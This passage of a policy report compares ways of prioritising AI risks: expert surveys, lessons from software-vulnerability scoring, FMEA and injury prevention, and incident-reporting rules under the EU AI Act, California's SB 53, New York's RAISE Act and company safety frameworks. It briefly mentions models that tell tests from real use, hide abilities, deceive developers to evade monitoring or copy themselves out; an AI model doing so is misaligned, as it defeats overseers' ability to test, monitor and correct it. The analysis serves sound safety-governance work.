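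Each area had very few raters. The researchers made 546 assessments of 105 areas, or about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues kept any area with at least three ratings on each question. Forecasting came first because three people all gave it the maximum score for importance. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, its promise score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. If one had answered 3, it would have dropped out of the top five. O'Brien and colleagues call the results "directional", which seems fair for the broad groups but seems to overstate how reliable the order within them is.

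The raters also had a stake in the results. Invitations came mainly from a list of researchers who were first author on key publications in each area, so many respondents were probably judging their own field. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders, but researchers tend to choose fields where they think progress is possible, and few would tell a funder that $10 million would make no difference to their field.

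Multiplying the two averages has the same weakness as multiplying ranks in a risk matrix. The answers also measure agreement rather than the size of the effect. Two areas could both score 5 for importance if all their raters were certain of a significant benefit, even if one would halve the risk of severe harm and the other would cut it by a tenth.

Six of the top ten areas involve better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The word "measurable" probably raised their ranking, because a new evaluation produces scores that a funder can see within two years. But an evaluation reduces harm only if somebody acts on it, and a company could learn that its model can help build a biological weapon and release it anyway.

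Even using a fixed sum affects the order. The 80,000 Hours framework described earlier measures the effect of doubling the effort on a problem, while O'Brien and colleagues add $10 million to each. That sum would triple the budget of a field with $5 million but add only 1% to one with $1 billion, so the same field could easily look tractable under one definition and intractable under the other.

### Security priorities by importance and by cost

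A newer paper, which covers only AI security, ranks priorities once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness. The top priorities on the two lists are of different kinds. The AI security company Irregular wrote the paper with the research organisation RAND and others, with input from more than 20 experts, and summarises it in *Introducing AI Security Priorities*.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Irregular |
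|---|---|---|
| Does well once cost counts | Forecasting abilities, testing for dangerous ones, monitoring agents | Shared resources, assessment protocols, incident response practices |
| Important but hard | Access control, supply-chain security, confidential computing, understanding models | Partnerships between AI companies and governments, wide adoption of confidential computing |

Cost-effectiveness depends on both a measure's benefit and its cost, so it is closer to the "promise" score than to tractability alone. Many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out, according to Irregular, and no single actor can take on all of them.

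Both groups consider confidential computing important and difficult, and both favour tests or assessments when money is short. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but AI security is a small field, and some of the same people may have influenced both lists.

Irregular works with AI companies, other businesses and governments, so it could gain business if they take the lists seriously. That is a reason to discount its warnings about urgency. The difference between the two lists is easier to trust, because a security company could probably find work in either. The most likely exception is assessments, which a company like Irregular might carry out itself.

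### Does counting tractability reward easy work?

People who work on hard problems have good reason to distrust rankings by tractability. The crudest version puts a chatbot's wrong date at the top because anyone can correct it in an hour. Accounting for the size of the harm fixes this, but the ranking still favours quick and visible progress. If funders always choose work that shows results in two years, they may never start a programme that needs ten. The neglected field will then still look intractable in the next survey, partly because nobody has paid for the early work.

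This is a sound objection to using one budget and one deadline for everything. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put slow or expensive research at a disadvantage, and they list the eight important but difficult areas separately for that reason. A low score at $10 million may mean that the programme needs $100 million. Suppose two programmes would lower the chance of a catastrophe by these amounts, in percentage points:

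| Programme | With $10 million | With $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Secure hardware for AI data centres | 0.05 | 2.0 |

Testing lowers the chance six times as much as hardware with the smaller budget, but hardware lowers it two and a half times as much as testing with the larger one. Ten foundations with $10 million each, all working from the first column, would fund testing and together lower the chance by 0.8 points, whereas pooling their money to fund hardware would lower it by 2 points.

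The argument for a bigger budget has limits, because the people running any failing programme can claim that it only needs more money. The argument is more convincing when engineers already know roughly what to build. Companies have controlled access to computers for decades, so doing the same for AI models may be mainly a matter of money and cooperation. Nobody knows whether ten times the money would reveal how a large model reasons. A survey could help by covering several budgets and recording whether an area scored low because of too little money, too little time or the lack of any promising method.

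People can still restrict a system's use if no realistic budget makes it safe. Saeri and colleagues write that a catastrophic risk nobody can effectively mitigate may call for limits on deployment, a pause in developing the most advanced models, or changes that help society cope. Their second scenario probably excludes the more drastic of these measures, because few experts would call a worldwide pause "pragmatic". The 12% that remains for dangerous capabilities is therefore the panel's estimate after moderate measures, and stricter ones might lower it further.

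O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left governance out of their list, so a low tractability score there means only that the problem is hard to solve through technical research. For example, a hospital that can't make its triage model reliable can switch it off immediately. It would lose the model's benefits, and patients could be worse off if nurses miss more cases of sepsis without it. But this would remove the risk from the model's errors at almost no financial cost.

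A restriction's tractability also depends on who imposes it. If one developer holds back a dangerous model, it may lose customers to a rival that releases a similar one, and the public may be no safer. A regulator that can bind both companies avoids that problem, but only within its own borders.

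## What did other safety fields learn from reordering failures?

Software security, engineering and injury prevention have each changed how they order failures. Security teams that rank flaws by likelihood of exploitation usually catch more exploited flaws, with much less work, than teams that rank by severity. Car makers instead gave severity more weight, because their old formula could rank a fatal fault below an annoying one. Injury researchers found that sorting deaths by intent hid causes they could address. AI developers can copy some of these methods, but they lack most of the data those methods rely on.

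### Software flaws: severity or likelihood of attack?

In 2022, the public catalogue of software flaws grew by 25,068 entries, while companies fixed only about 15% of their open flaws in a typical month. Two free scores help them choose:

- **CVSS** (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10, using properties of the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker needs a password.
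- **EPSS** (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, using signals such as published attack code.

In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues compared the two on about 192,000 flaws. They scored every flaw as of 1 December 2022, then checked which ones attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days. *Coverage* is the share of exploited flaws that following a rule would have fixed, and *efficiency* is the share of fixes that would have gone to exploited flaws. The efficiency figures in the first two rows are derived from the paper's other numbers.

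| Rule | Flaws to fix | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 58.1% (about 110,000) | 82.1% | About 6% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 7.3% (just under 14,000) | 82% | About 46% |
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | About 15% (28,000) | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS, with the same effort | About 15% (28,000) | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| US government list of flaws known to be exploited | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

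The first two rules cover the same share of exploited flaws. But under the severity rule, roughly 104,000 fixes go to flaws with no recorded attack that month, compared with fewer than 8,000 under the likelihood rule.

Jacobs and colleagues helped to build EPSS, so they were testing their own product. Their sensors mostly detect attacks over networks and are less suited to detecting those on medical devices or industrial equipment. The test also counts failed attempts. More importantly, it treats all exploited flaws alike, whether they let an attacker deface a web page or shut down a hospital. CVSS base scores don't measure the chance of attack, so the comparison shows that severity is a poor substitute for likelihood, but it doesn't show that severity is unimportant.

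EPSS did less well in an independent test. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) ranked 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025 by each score as it stood 30 days after publication. Of the 40 flaws that joined the US government's list in the following 180 days, the top 5% by EPSS included 16 and the top 5% by CVSS included five. For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, the top 5% by CVSS included four of 11 and the top 5% by EPSS included three. In both periods, more than half of the exploited flaws were in neither top 5%.

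Ties explain some of the trouble with CVSS. In the 2025 test, 1,678 of the 1,919 flaws on the CVSS list scored 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the tie by publication date, so most of the "severity" list was in date order. Other ways of breaking the tie could have raised the CVSS total to nine at most, still well below 16. In the 2026 test, the CVSS total could have been anything from one to five depending on the tie-break, enough to reverse the result.

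The second test was probably harder for EPSS because it covered only new flaws that weren't yet on the government's list, so there was less evidence to base the scores on. *FORGE* (2026) cites earlier research that similarly found that EPSS scores are often low or missing when severe flaws are added to the list.

Practitioners tend to combine the approaches. In April 2026, Anthropic advised security teams to fix flaws on the government's list first and "use EPSS to prioritize the rest", according to O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate*. The essay also notes that EPSS gives each flaw one score for the whole internet. A company still has to work out whether its own copy of the software is exposed and what an attacker could reach through it.

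The EPSS method would be hard to copy for most AI failures. Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million dated records of exploitation, more than 4,000 times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database in June 2026. A developer may have enough data on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, because its logs could contain millions of attempts. Nobody has such data on pandemics engineered with AI, and a score trained on past attacks would probably be close to zero for them.

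Such a score would also become less accurate over time. The third version of EPSS did so slightly over two years, according to *Introducing EPSS v4* by Empirical Security, the company that maintains EPSS. AI models and the ways people attack them change faster than most software, so a score for jailbreaks might need retraining every few weeks.

The test itself is easier to borrow. In January, a developer could list the 5% of its known weaknesses it would fix first under each of several orderings. In July, it could count how many of the weaknesses people had exploited were on each list. This would answer Hjørland's objection that people who classify things cannot find out by observation which order helps, at least for failures common enough to count.

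### Why car makers stopped multiplying

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding faults before a product reaches customers. Engineers list the ways each part or production step could fail and rank each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection. A high detection rank means the factory is unlikely to notice the fault. Traditionally, engineers multiplied the three ranks to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, then worked down from the highest.

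Here are two invented faults in a car:

| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A steering joint snaps at speed | 10 | 4 | 4 | 160 |
| A door seal leaks and ruins the carpet | 5 | 7 | 6 | 210 |

The leaking seal ranks above the steering joint, although a steering joint failure can kill. Severity has no more weight than frequency or difficulty of detection, so minor faults that are common and hard to spot can outrank rare disasters. This is a three-factor version of the problem with risk matrices.

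The risk priority number also falls when a factory improves its inspections. If the steering joint's detection rank had been 8 before the factory bought a better scanner, the number would have fallen from 320 to 160, even though the factory would still be making as many weak joints.

Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Major Advance* (2020) gives an example in which two faults tie. The first is ranked 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and the second is ranked 3, 8 and 10, so the ranks multiply to 240 for both. Inspectors catch nearly all cases of the first fault, but any that escape can kill. The second fault can only annoy customers. The older approach partly dealt with this by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of the product of its ranks.

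In June 2019, two trade bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA), merged their manuals into one handbook (AIAG, 2019). The handbook replaces the product of the ranks with an *action priority* table, where engineers look up their combination of ranks to find a priority of high, medium or low. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection, which makes it harder for a good inspection record to offset a deadly fault. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard for FMEA, has since introduced the method too.

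The argument for the table is based on arithmetic and values. It doesn't show that factories using the table ship fewer dangerous cars, so the evidence is weaker than for EPSS. The two fields also faced different problems. Security teams had thousands of flaws tied near the top of the severity scale and good data on attacks, so likelihood was the more useful way to separate them. Car engineers already counted likelihood, but in a formula that let a low likelihood cancel out a high severity.

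AI developers could adopt a similar table without estimating exact probabilities. The old rule for severities of 9 and 10 may be even more useful to them because it doesn't require any estimate of frequency. It works much like the list of events that Gomez and colleagues would always escalate.

The other two ranks are harder to transfer to AI. A factory that has made the same joint for years knows roughly how often it breaks, whereas a developer may replace its model within months. If most catastrophic risks get a severity of 10, their order will depend on occurrence, the rank for which developers have the least evidence.

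Detection ranks are harder to trust for AI models than for steering joints, because some models can distinguish tests from real use. A developer might therefore give a reassuring detection rank to the kind of failure that its tests miss. An FMEA also ranks only the failures that somebody thought to list, which is a bigger limitation for a general-purpose model than for a door seal.

### Counting the same deaths two ways

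The International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to code causes of death, long sorted injuries by intent first. A coder chose between accident, suicide, homicide and a few other categories, then recorded the mechanism, such as a fall or a firearm. CDC's *Recommended Framework for Presenting Injury Mortality Data* (1997), from the US public health agency, rearranged the codes into a matrix with mechanisms as rows and intents as columns. These are three of its rows for 1993, with the totals for all injuries:

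| Mechanism | Unintentional | Suicide | Homicide | Undetermined | Police action or war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearm | 1,521 | 18,940 | 18,253 | 563 | 318 | 39,595 |
| Poisoning | 8,537 | 5,271 | 59 | 1,903 | 0 | 15,770 |
| Road traffic | 40,899 | 108 | No code | 14 | No code | 41,021 |
| All injuries | 87,598 | 31,102 | 25,653 | 3,419 | 364 | 148,136 |

The table's rows group deaths by method, such as firearms, and its columns group them by intent, such as suicide. The traditional list of the ten leading causes of death ranked accidents fifth, suicide ninth and homicide tenth. It didn't include firearms, although they killed more people than HIV, which ranked eighth with 37,267 deaths, and nearly as many as road traffic.

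CDC said it made the change because research suggested that altering products and surroundings was the most effective way to reduce injuries, and that this worked regardless of intent. It kept intent as a column because intent still mattered for measures meant to change people's behaviour. The matrix is still used, in a version for newer codes, and CSTE's *Mortality Surveillance Data Frameworks Quality Control and Resources* (2025), a guide from an association of US epidemiologists, describes it.

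This is probably the easiest of the three reforms to copy. With separate fields for mechanism and intent, an AI incident database could total falsehoods by either one. An "undetermined" column for intent would also help. Coders couldn't establish the intent behind 12% of poisoning deaths in 1993, but the poisoning total still includes them.

The matrix can't separate cases that its underlying codes combine. Those codes had no separate entry for killing someone with a car, so the road-traffic row shows no murders. AI categories would have similar gaps, and editors would have to fill them faster than the disease classification is revised, which is roughly every ten years.

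The bigger difference is that the US death totals are close to complete, because trained coders work from a certificate for each death. A matrix of AI incidents would be built from press reports and would share their biases.

### Where can someone interrupt the harm?

William Haddon, a physician who led the US road-safety agency, sorted the causes of injuries by when and where someone could intervene. The rows of his matrix are before, during and after the event, and the columns are the person, the thing that does the damage, and the surroundings. For a car crash, *A life course approach to injury prevention* puts good brakes under "before" and "vehicle", and wearing a seat belt under "during" and "person".

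The triage death fits the same grid:

| Phase | Patient and staff | Software | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the low score | Nurses learn that missing tests distort scores | The model gives no score without a blood test | Managers test each rule before using it |
| While the woman waits | A nurse reassesses her | The system raises an alarm after an hour | Enough staff are on duty to recheck patients |
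| After she gets worse | Staff recognise sepsis quickly | Logs identify other patients at risk | Antibiotics are close at hand |

Haddon also listed ten countermeasures, ordered from removing the hazard to repairing the damage. The wording below adapts *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)*, and the AI examples are illustrative.

| Countermeasure | Example from injury prevention | Possible use in AI |
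|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Stop making a dangerous toy | Decide not to build a system |
| Reduce its amount | Lower the top speed of cars | Cap what an agent can spend |
| Prevent its release | Safety catches on guns | Require approval for each deletion |
| Slow or spread its release | Slower-burning cloth | Limit requests per hour |
| Separate it from people in space or time | Power lines out of reach | Keep test agents off the internet |
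| Put up a barrier | Barriers between opposing lanes | Filter a model's answers |
| Change its basic qualities | Signposts that give way when a car hits them | Make an agent's actions reversible |
| Strengthen whoever is exposed | Treat brittle bones | Fix flaws in software that agents might attack |
| Limit the damage under way | Fast emergency care | Shut down an agent when an alarm sounds |
| Repair and rehabilitate | Long-term treatment | Restore backups and compensate victims |

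Targeting the largest cause of an injury isn't always the best way to reduce harm. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, report that between half and three-quarters of drivers who caused their own fatal crashes had been drinking, so a planner who sorted by cause would start with alcohol. Baker and Haddon argue for choosing whatever reduces losses most. They point out that guardrails and airbags protect drunk, inexperienced and suicidal drivers, as well as drivers whose brakes fail.

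They also preferred "passive" measures, which work without anyone's cooperation. In one test they describe, professionally made television messages failed to increase seat belt use. A rule that nurses must double-check a triage score has the same weakness because it depends on busy people remembering it, while software that withholds the score does not depend on their memory.

### Carbon monoxide and catalytic converters

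Catalytic converters show how targeting a mechanism can reduce both accidental and deliberate deaths. The United States introduced them in cars from 1975 to cut pollution, including carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas in exhaust fumes. Mott, Wolfe and colleagues examined deaths from the gas between 1968 and 1998 in *National Vehicle Emissions Policies and Practices and Declining US Carbon Monoxide-Related Mortality*. The rate of accidental carbon monoxide deaths in vehicles fell by 81.3% after converters arrived, according to HealthDay's *Catalytic Converters Tied to Sharp Drop in Poisoning Deaths* (2002). The rate of suicides with exhaust gas fell by about half, from 10.0 to 4.9 per million people a year, according to *A Brief Analysis of Suicide Methods and Trends in Virginia*.

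Researchers dispute how much of the fall in suicides was due to the converters. *Recent trends in an uncommon method of carbon monoxide suicide* says that nobody has substantiated the link in Australia, where such suicides had risen substantially by 1995 even though converters and emission limits dated from the 1980s. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports that suicides with exhaust gas fell in five of eight countries and rose in two.

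A second dispute is whether people turn to other methods. The best evidence comes from household gas, which many countries made less poisonous between the 1950s and the 1990s. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* found that suicides with household gas fell in all 13 countries with usable figures, but suicides by other methods rose by 25% to 66% in eight of them. Other social changes may have caused some of that rise.

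Even if people did switch methods, total suicides could still fall. Suppose a country has 100 suicides a year, 40 of them with household gas, and safer gas reduces those 40 to two. If the other 60 rise by 25% to 75, the total is 77, or 23 fewer deaths. If they rise by 66% to about 100, the total is about 102 and the measure has saved nobody. Gas deaths fall to two in both cases, so you can't tell from them alone whether the measure saved lives.

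Accidental deaths don't raise this problem, because someone protected from accidental poisoning doesn't look for another method. Similarly, the voice-cloning thief may look for another method when blocked, but nobody is trying to cause the gap-filling error. A developer judging a safeguard should therefore count deliberate and accidental harms separately and check whether the deliberate ones have moved elsewhere.

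Haddon's approach needs fewer records than EPSS or FMEA because a planner can list points of intervention for an event that has never happened. *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* used his matrix to prepare for a future pandemic, and planners chose the most feasible or influential actions in each cell. An AI developer could do the same for the theft of a model's weights.

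The approach suits harms that have a clear before, during and after. It's less helpful for a gradual loss of jobs or a slow concentration of power, where no single event separates the phases. For a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond, the last row of the matrix would be empty, so planners would have to rely on the measures in the first two rows.

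## Which ordering do laws and company safety frameworks use?

Laws and company safety frameworks both rank failures first by severity. Most legal reporting duties begin after somebody has died or suffered serious harm, whereas companies choose which risks to track by the harm a model might one day make possible. Laws in California and New York also include a test that resembles intent, which excludes some very large accidents. Preventability plays almost no part, although New York's legislature once passed a bill that used it.

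### Reporting deadlines in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, whatever anyone intended. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must report such an incident to the national authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked, includes these deadlines:

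| What happened | Days to report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A "widespread infringement", which affects people in several member states | 2 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 |

These are the latest dates allowed. A provider must report immediately once it finds a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in fatal cases as soon as it suspects a link.

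The deadlines don't strictly follow severity. A provider has two days to report a ruined water system, even if nobody was harmed, and ten days to report a death. This may be because officials can still contain a spreading disruption, though a faulty triage model could also kill a second patient within those ten days.

The duty applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, and a system's purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. Triage software for emergency patients is on the list, while a voice-cloning program and a permit chatbot probably aren't. The trading agents behind the blackout are harder to classify. For electricity supply, the list covers safety components, which include both components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property and components whose failure endangers them. A regulator could argue that the blackout puts the agents in the second group, while the firms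 could reply that trading software isn't a component of the electricity supply. If the firms are right, nobody would have to file a report under this rule, even if eleven people died.

Even the triage death might not lead to a report under the AI Act. If the software is legally a medical device, the Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical-device law has its own reporting rules.

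After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also inform the authorities before changing the system in ways that could affect later findings about the cause. Severity therefore determines which incidents are investigated, and the provider then looks for the mechanism. A near miss with the same mechanism does not trigger this investigation because the definition of a reportable incident mainly covers harm that has already happened, as Sidhu and colleagues point out.

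### When the EU duties start

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

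The amendment didn't change the reporting article, so the duty to report may already formally exist. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, so the duty probably has no practical effect before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private hospital could keep using a triage model from 2026 for years without the model's provider having to file a report. Providers of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

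Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to the rule quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the template for these reports to November 2025 and links it to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code uses the same limits of 2, 10 and 15 days, and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. Signatories would have to report such a theft even if nobody was hurt.

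### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

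| Clause | Event | Does it require harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| 2 | A "catastrophic risk" comes true | Yes, normally more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| 3 | Someone loses control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| 4 | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | No, but the conduct must show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk |

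The first clause doesn't cover most of the danger from stolen weights. Suppose thieves copy a model in January and use it in October to plan an attack that injures someone. In January the developer has nothing to report under this clause. The 15 days arguably start only when the developer discovers the injury and connects it to the stolen copy. It may never do so, and even if it does, nobody can get the weights back by then.

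A loss of control that injures nobody is reportable only if it meets the fourth clause. If a model openly copies itself to an outside server, the developer has lost control of the copy, but the model hasn't deceived anyone. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself to get round its controls.

Only the fourth clause depends on the model's intent. It sensibly excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, since otherwise the developers that looked hardest for deception would have the most to report. But deceiving a user doesn't qualify, and the developer has to judge whether the behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

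SB 53 requires faster reporting in emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. However, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already occurred. Read literally, the 24-hour rule doesn't apply when a developer learns that thieves are about to use its stolen model in an attack, unless the theft has already hurt someone.

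Other parts of the law apply before any harm occurs. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Officials could learn from these summaries that a model resists oversight, but that depends on what the developer looked for.

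### Would it be a crime if a human had done it?

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" by both the severity of the harm and what the model does. The model could materially contribute to the deaths or injuries in the second row of the table, or to the property damage, in a single incident. It must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

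Murder generally requires an intent to kill or a conscious disregard for life, so this part of the test reintroduces intent. Suppose an AI agent runs a hospital pharmacy without supervision and 60 patients die of overdoses. If the agent raised the doses to free up beds, the case clearly fits, because a human who did so would be guilty of murder. If it mixed up milligrams and micrograms, the fit is less clear, because a human pharmacist who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, which isn't on California's list.

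The definition also doesn't specify how much of the model's state of mind the imagined human should have. A court could give the human the model's apparent aim, but it would then have to decide what that aim was. Or it could look only at the act and presume that people intend the foreseeable results of what they do, which is one of the approaches Ayres and Balkin recommend. The first reading would probably exclude the mix-up, while the second might include it if the overdoses were foreseeable.

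An attack can also fall outside the definition because people direct it. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted, people made a few of the important decisions. If those decisions count as meaningful oversight, a similar attack that killed 60 people wouldn't fit the cyberattack clause, even if the model did most of the work. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, however many people it harms.

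None of this exempts a developer from other laws. Relatives of the 60 patients could presumably still sue, and prosecutors could bring other charges. But anyone who used reports under SB 53 to estimate how often AI causes mass deaths would miss many accidents.

### New York's two versions

The first version of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE Act; New York State Senate, 2025) defined an incident much more broadly. It would have required developers to report four kinds of event in which nobody was hurt, provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. "Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

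The governor signed that version in December 2025 and a replacement in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's definitions of a critical safety incident and a catastrophic risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Event in which nobody is hurt | First RAISE Act | SB 53 and final RAISE Act |
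|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Report, if it shows increased risk | No report |
| A model acts on its own without a user's request | Report, if it shows increased risk | No report, unless it deceives the developer |
| A developer's main safeguards fail | Report, if it shows increased risk | No report, unless the model got round them by deception |
| Someone uses a model without permission | Report, if it shows increased risk | No report |

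The final version lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 people to more than 50. It also keeps a 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with 15 days in California, though the deadline applies only to events that meet the definition. The 72 hours start as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation.

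The first version also had a broader test for crimes, which covered unsupervised conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. The pharmacy agent's mix-up could have met that test if it resembled gross negligence.

Preventability mattered there too. Harm that another person did with the model was attributable to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or safety procedures. A court would have had to judge all this in hindsight, but it is still the clearest use of preventability in any of these laws. The final version dropped it. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million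 to $1 million.

### How companies choose which risks to track

Companies can't wait for a catastrophe to decide which risks deserve attention, so their frameworks look at what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, concerns severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company gives most attention to risks that meet five criteria:

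| Criterion | What OpenAI looks for | What the criterion concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable way for a frontier model to lead to severe harm | Causal mechanism |
| Measurable | Tests that closely follow the relevant ability | The chance to see the harm coming |
| Severe | Harm large enough to meet the definition | Severity |
| Net new | Harm that people couldn't do at the same scale or cost with earlier tools | How much AI adds to the danger |
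| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody could feasibly repair | The chance to repair |

Only one criterion is about severity alone. Two concern the chance to prevent or repair harm. A risk ranks lower if nobody can measure it, because the company can't tell when to act, and higher if nobody can repair the harm, because there may be no second chance.

The repair criterion makes sense for setting priorities before a release. If a chatbot gives thousands of people a wrong permit deadline, the city can refund their fees, but no one can bring back the victims of an engineered pandemic. The criterion's weakness is that a harm may be reparable only in theory. A government could compensate everyone who loses a job to AI but choose not to.

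Focusing only on risks that can be measured is harder to defend. A company needs a test before it can promise to stop when a model reaches a certain ability. But if a model can tell when it is being tested, the risks that matter most may be the hardest to measure. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this with a second list of risks for research, which in 2025 included models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards. These risks don't yet have the same thresholds and safeguards as the three main ones, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

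For its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. In the September 2025 version, these "critical capability levels" cover misuse, including weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as the automation of AI research. The framework also takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. The company therefore selects risks by severity and groups them by something close to intent.

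Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, considered both severity and AI's contribution. It defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that a model directly causes and that wouldn't have happened without it. Anthropic has revised the policy several times, and the 2025 versions had thresholds for help with weapons and automating AI research.

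These choices now have legal consequences. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the final RAISE Act includes fines for those that don't. Both laws require the framework to address catastrophic risk as each state defines it, but they let each developer set its own thresholds. A company that leaves slow or hard-to-measure harms out of its framework may therefore have no duty to address them under either law.

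### How the EU code selects risks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies less choice. Signatories must assess four risks for every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society.

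To decide which of these other risks are systemic, companies consider whether the risk comes from the model's most advanced capabilities, whether it would significantly affect the EU market, and whether it can spread widely through products built on the model. A risk is more likely to count as systemic if, among other things, the harm would happen quickly, set off other harms, or be hard to reverse. Difficulty of reversal resembles OpenAI's repair criterion.

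The code does not require a risk to be measurable. This difference matters for manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main list in April 2025 and said it would handle it through other policies, such as its rules for users. A company that signs the code has to assess manipulation even if its tests are poor. This prevents companies from leaving out risks for convenience, but it could also produce long assessments with little evidence.

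### Should a report wait for harm?

A trigger that depends on harm is easy to enforce. A prosecutor can prove a death with a death certificate, and a company can hardly argue that it thought the event too minor to report. Such triggers also limit the number of reports. Suppose a developer's monitoring software raises 10,000 alerts a year, of which 20 are real control failures and one injures somebody. A law like California's would usually produce one report, which a small office could investigate properly. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already burden the staff who have to check them.

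But the other 19 failures might have the same cause as the one that injured somebody, and whether a failure injures anyone is partly luck. Officials who saw all 20 would have a better chance of finding the cause early. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries track near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used equivalent.

Waiting for harm before requiring a report is more acceptable when failures are frequent and limited, because a regulator can learn from one death caused by a triage failure and prevent the next. It makes less sense for a catastrophe, where a first report after 50 deaths may be too late. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes incident reports as meant to let governments intervene before events escalate, but most of California's definition of a reportable incident requires an injury first.

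The usual objection to earlier reporting triggers is that they are vague. Engineers could honestly disagree about whether an event shows "materially increased" risk, and a developer that fears bad publicity has a reason to prefer the less alarming judgment. The first RAISE Act had this problem too, because it required developers to report even a theft of model weights only if there was evidence of increased risk.

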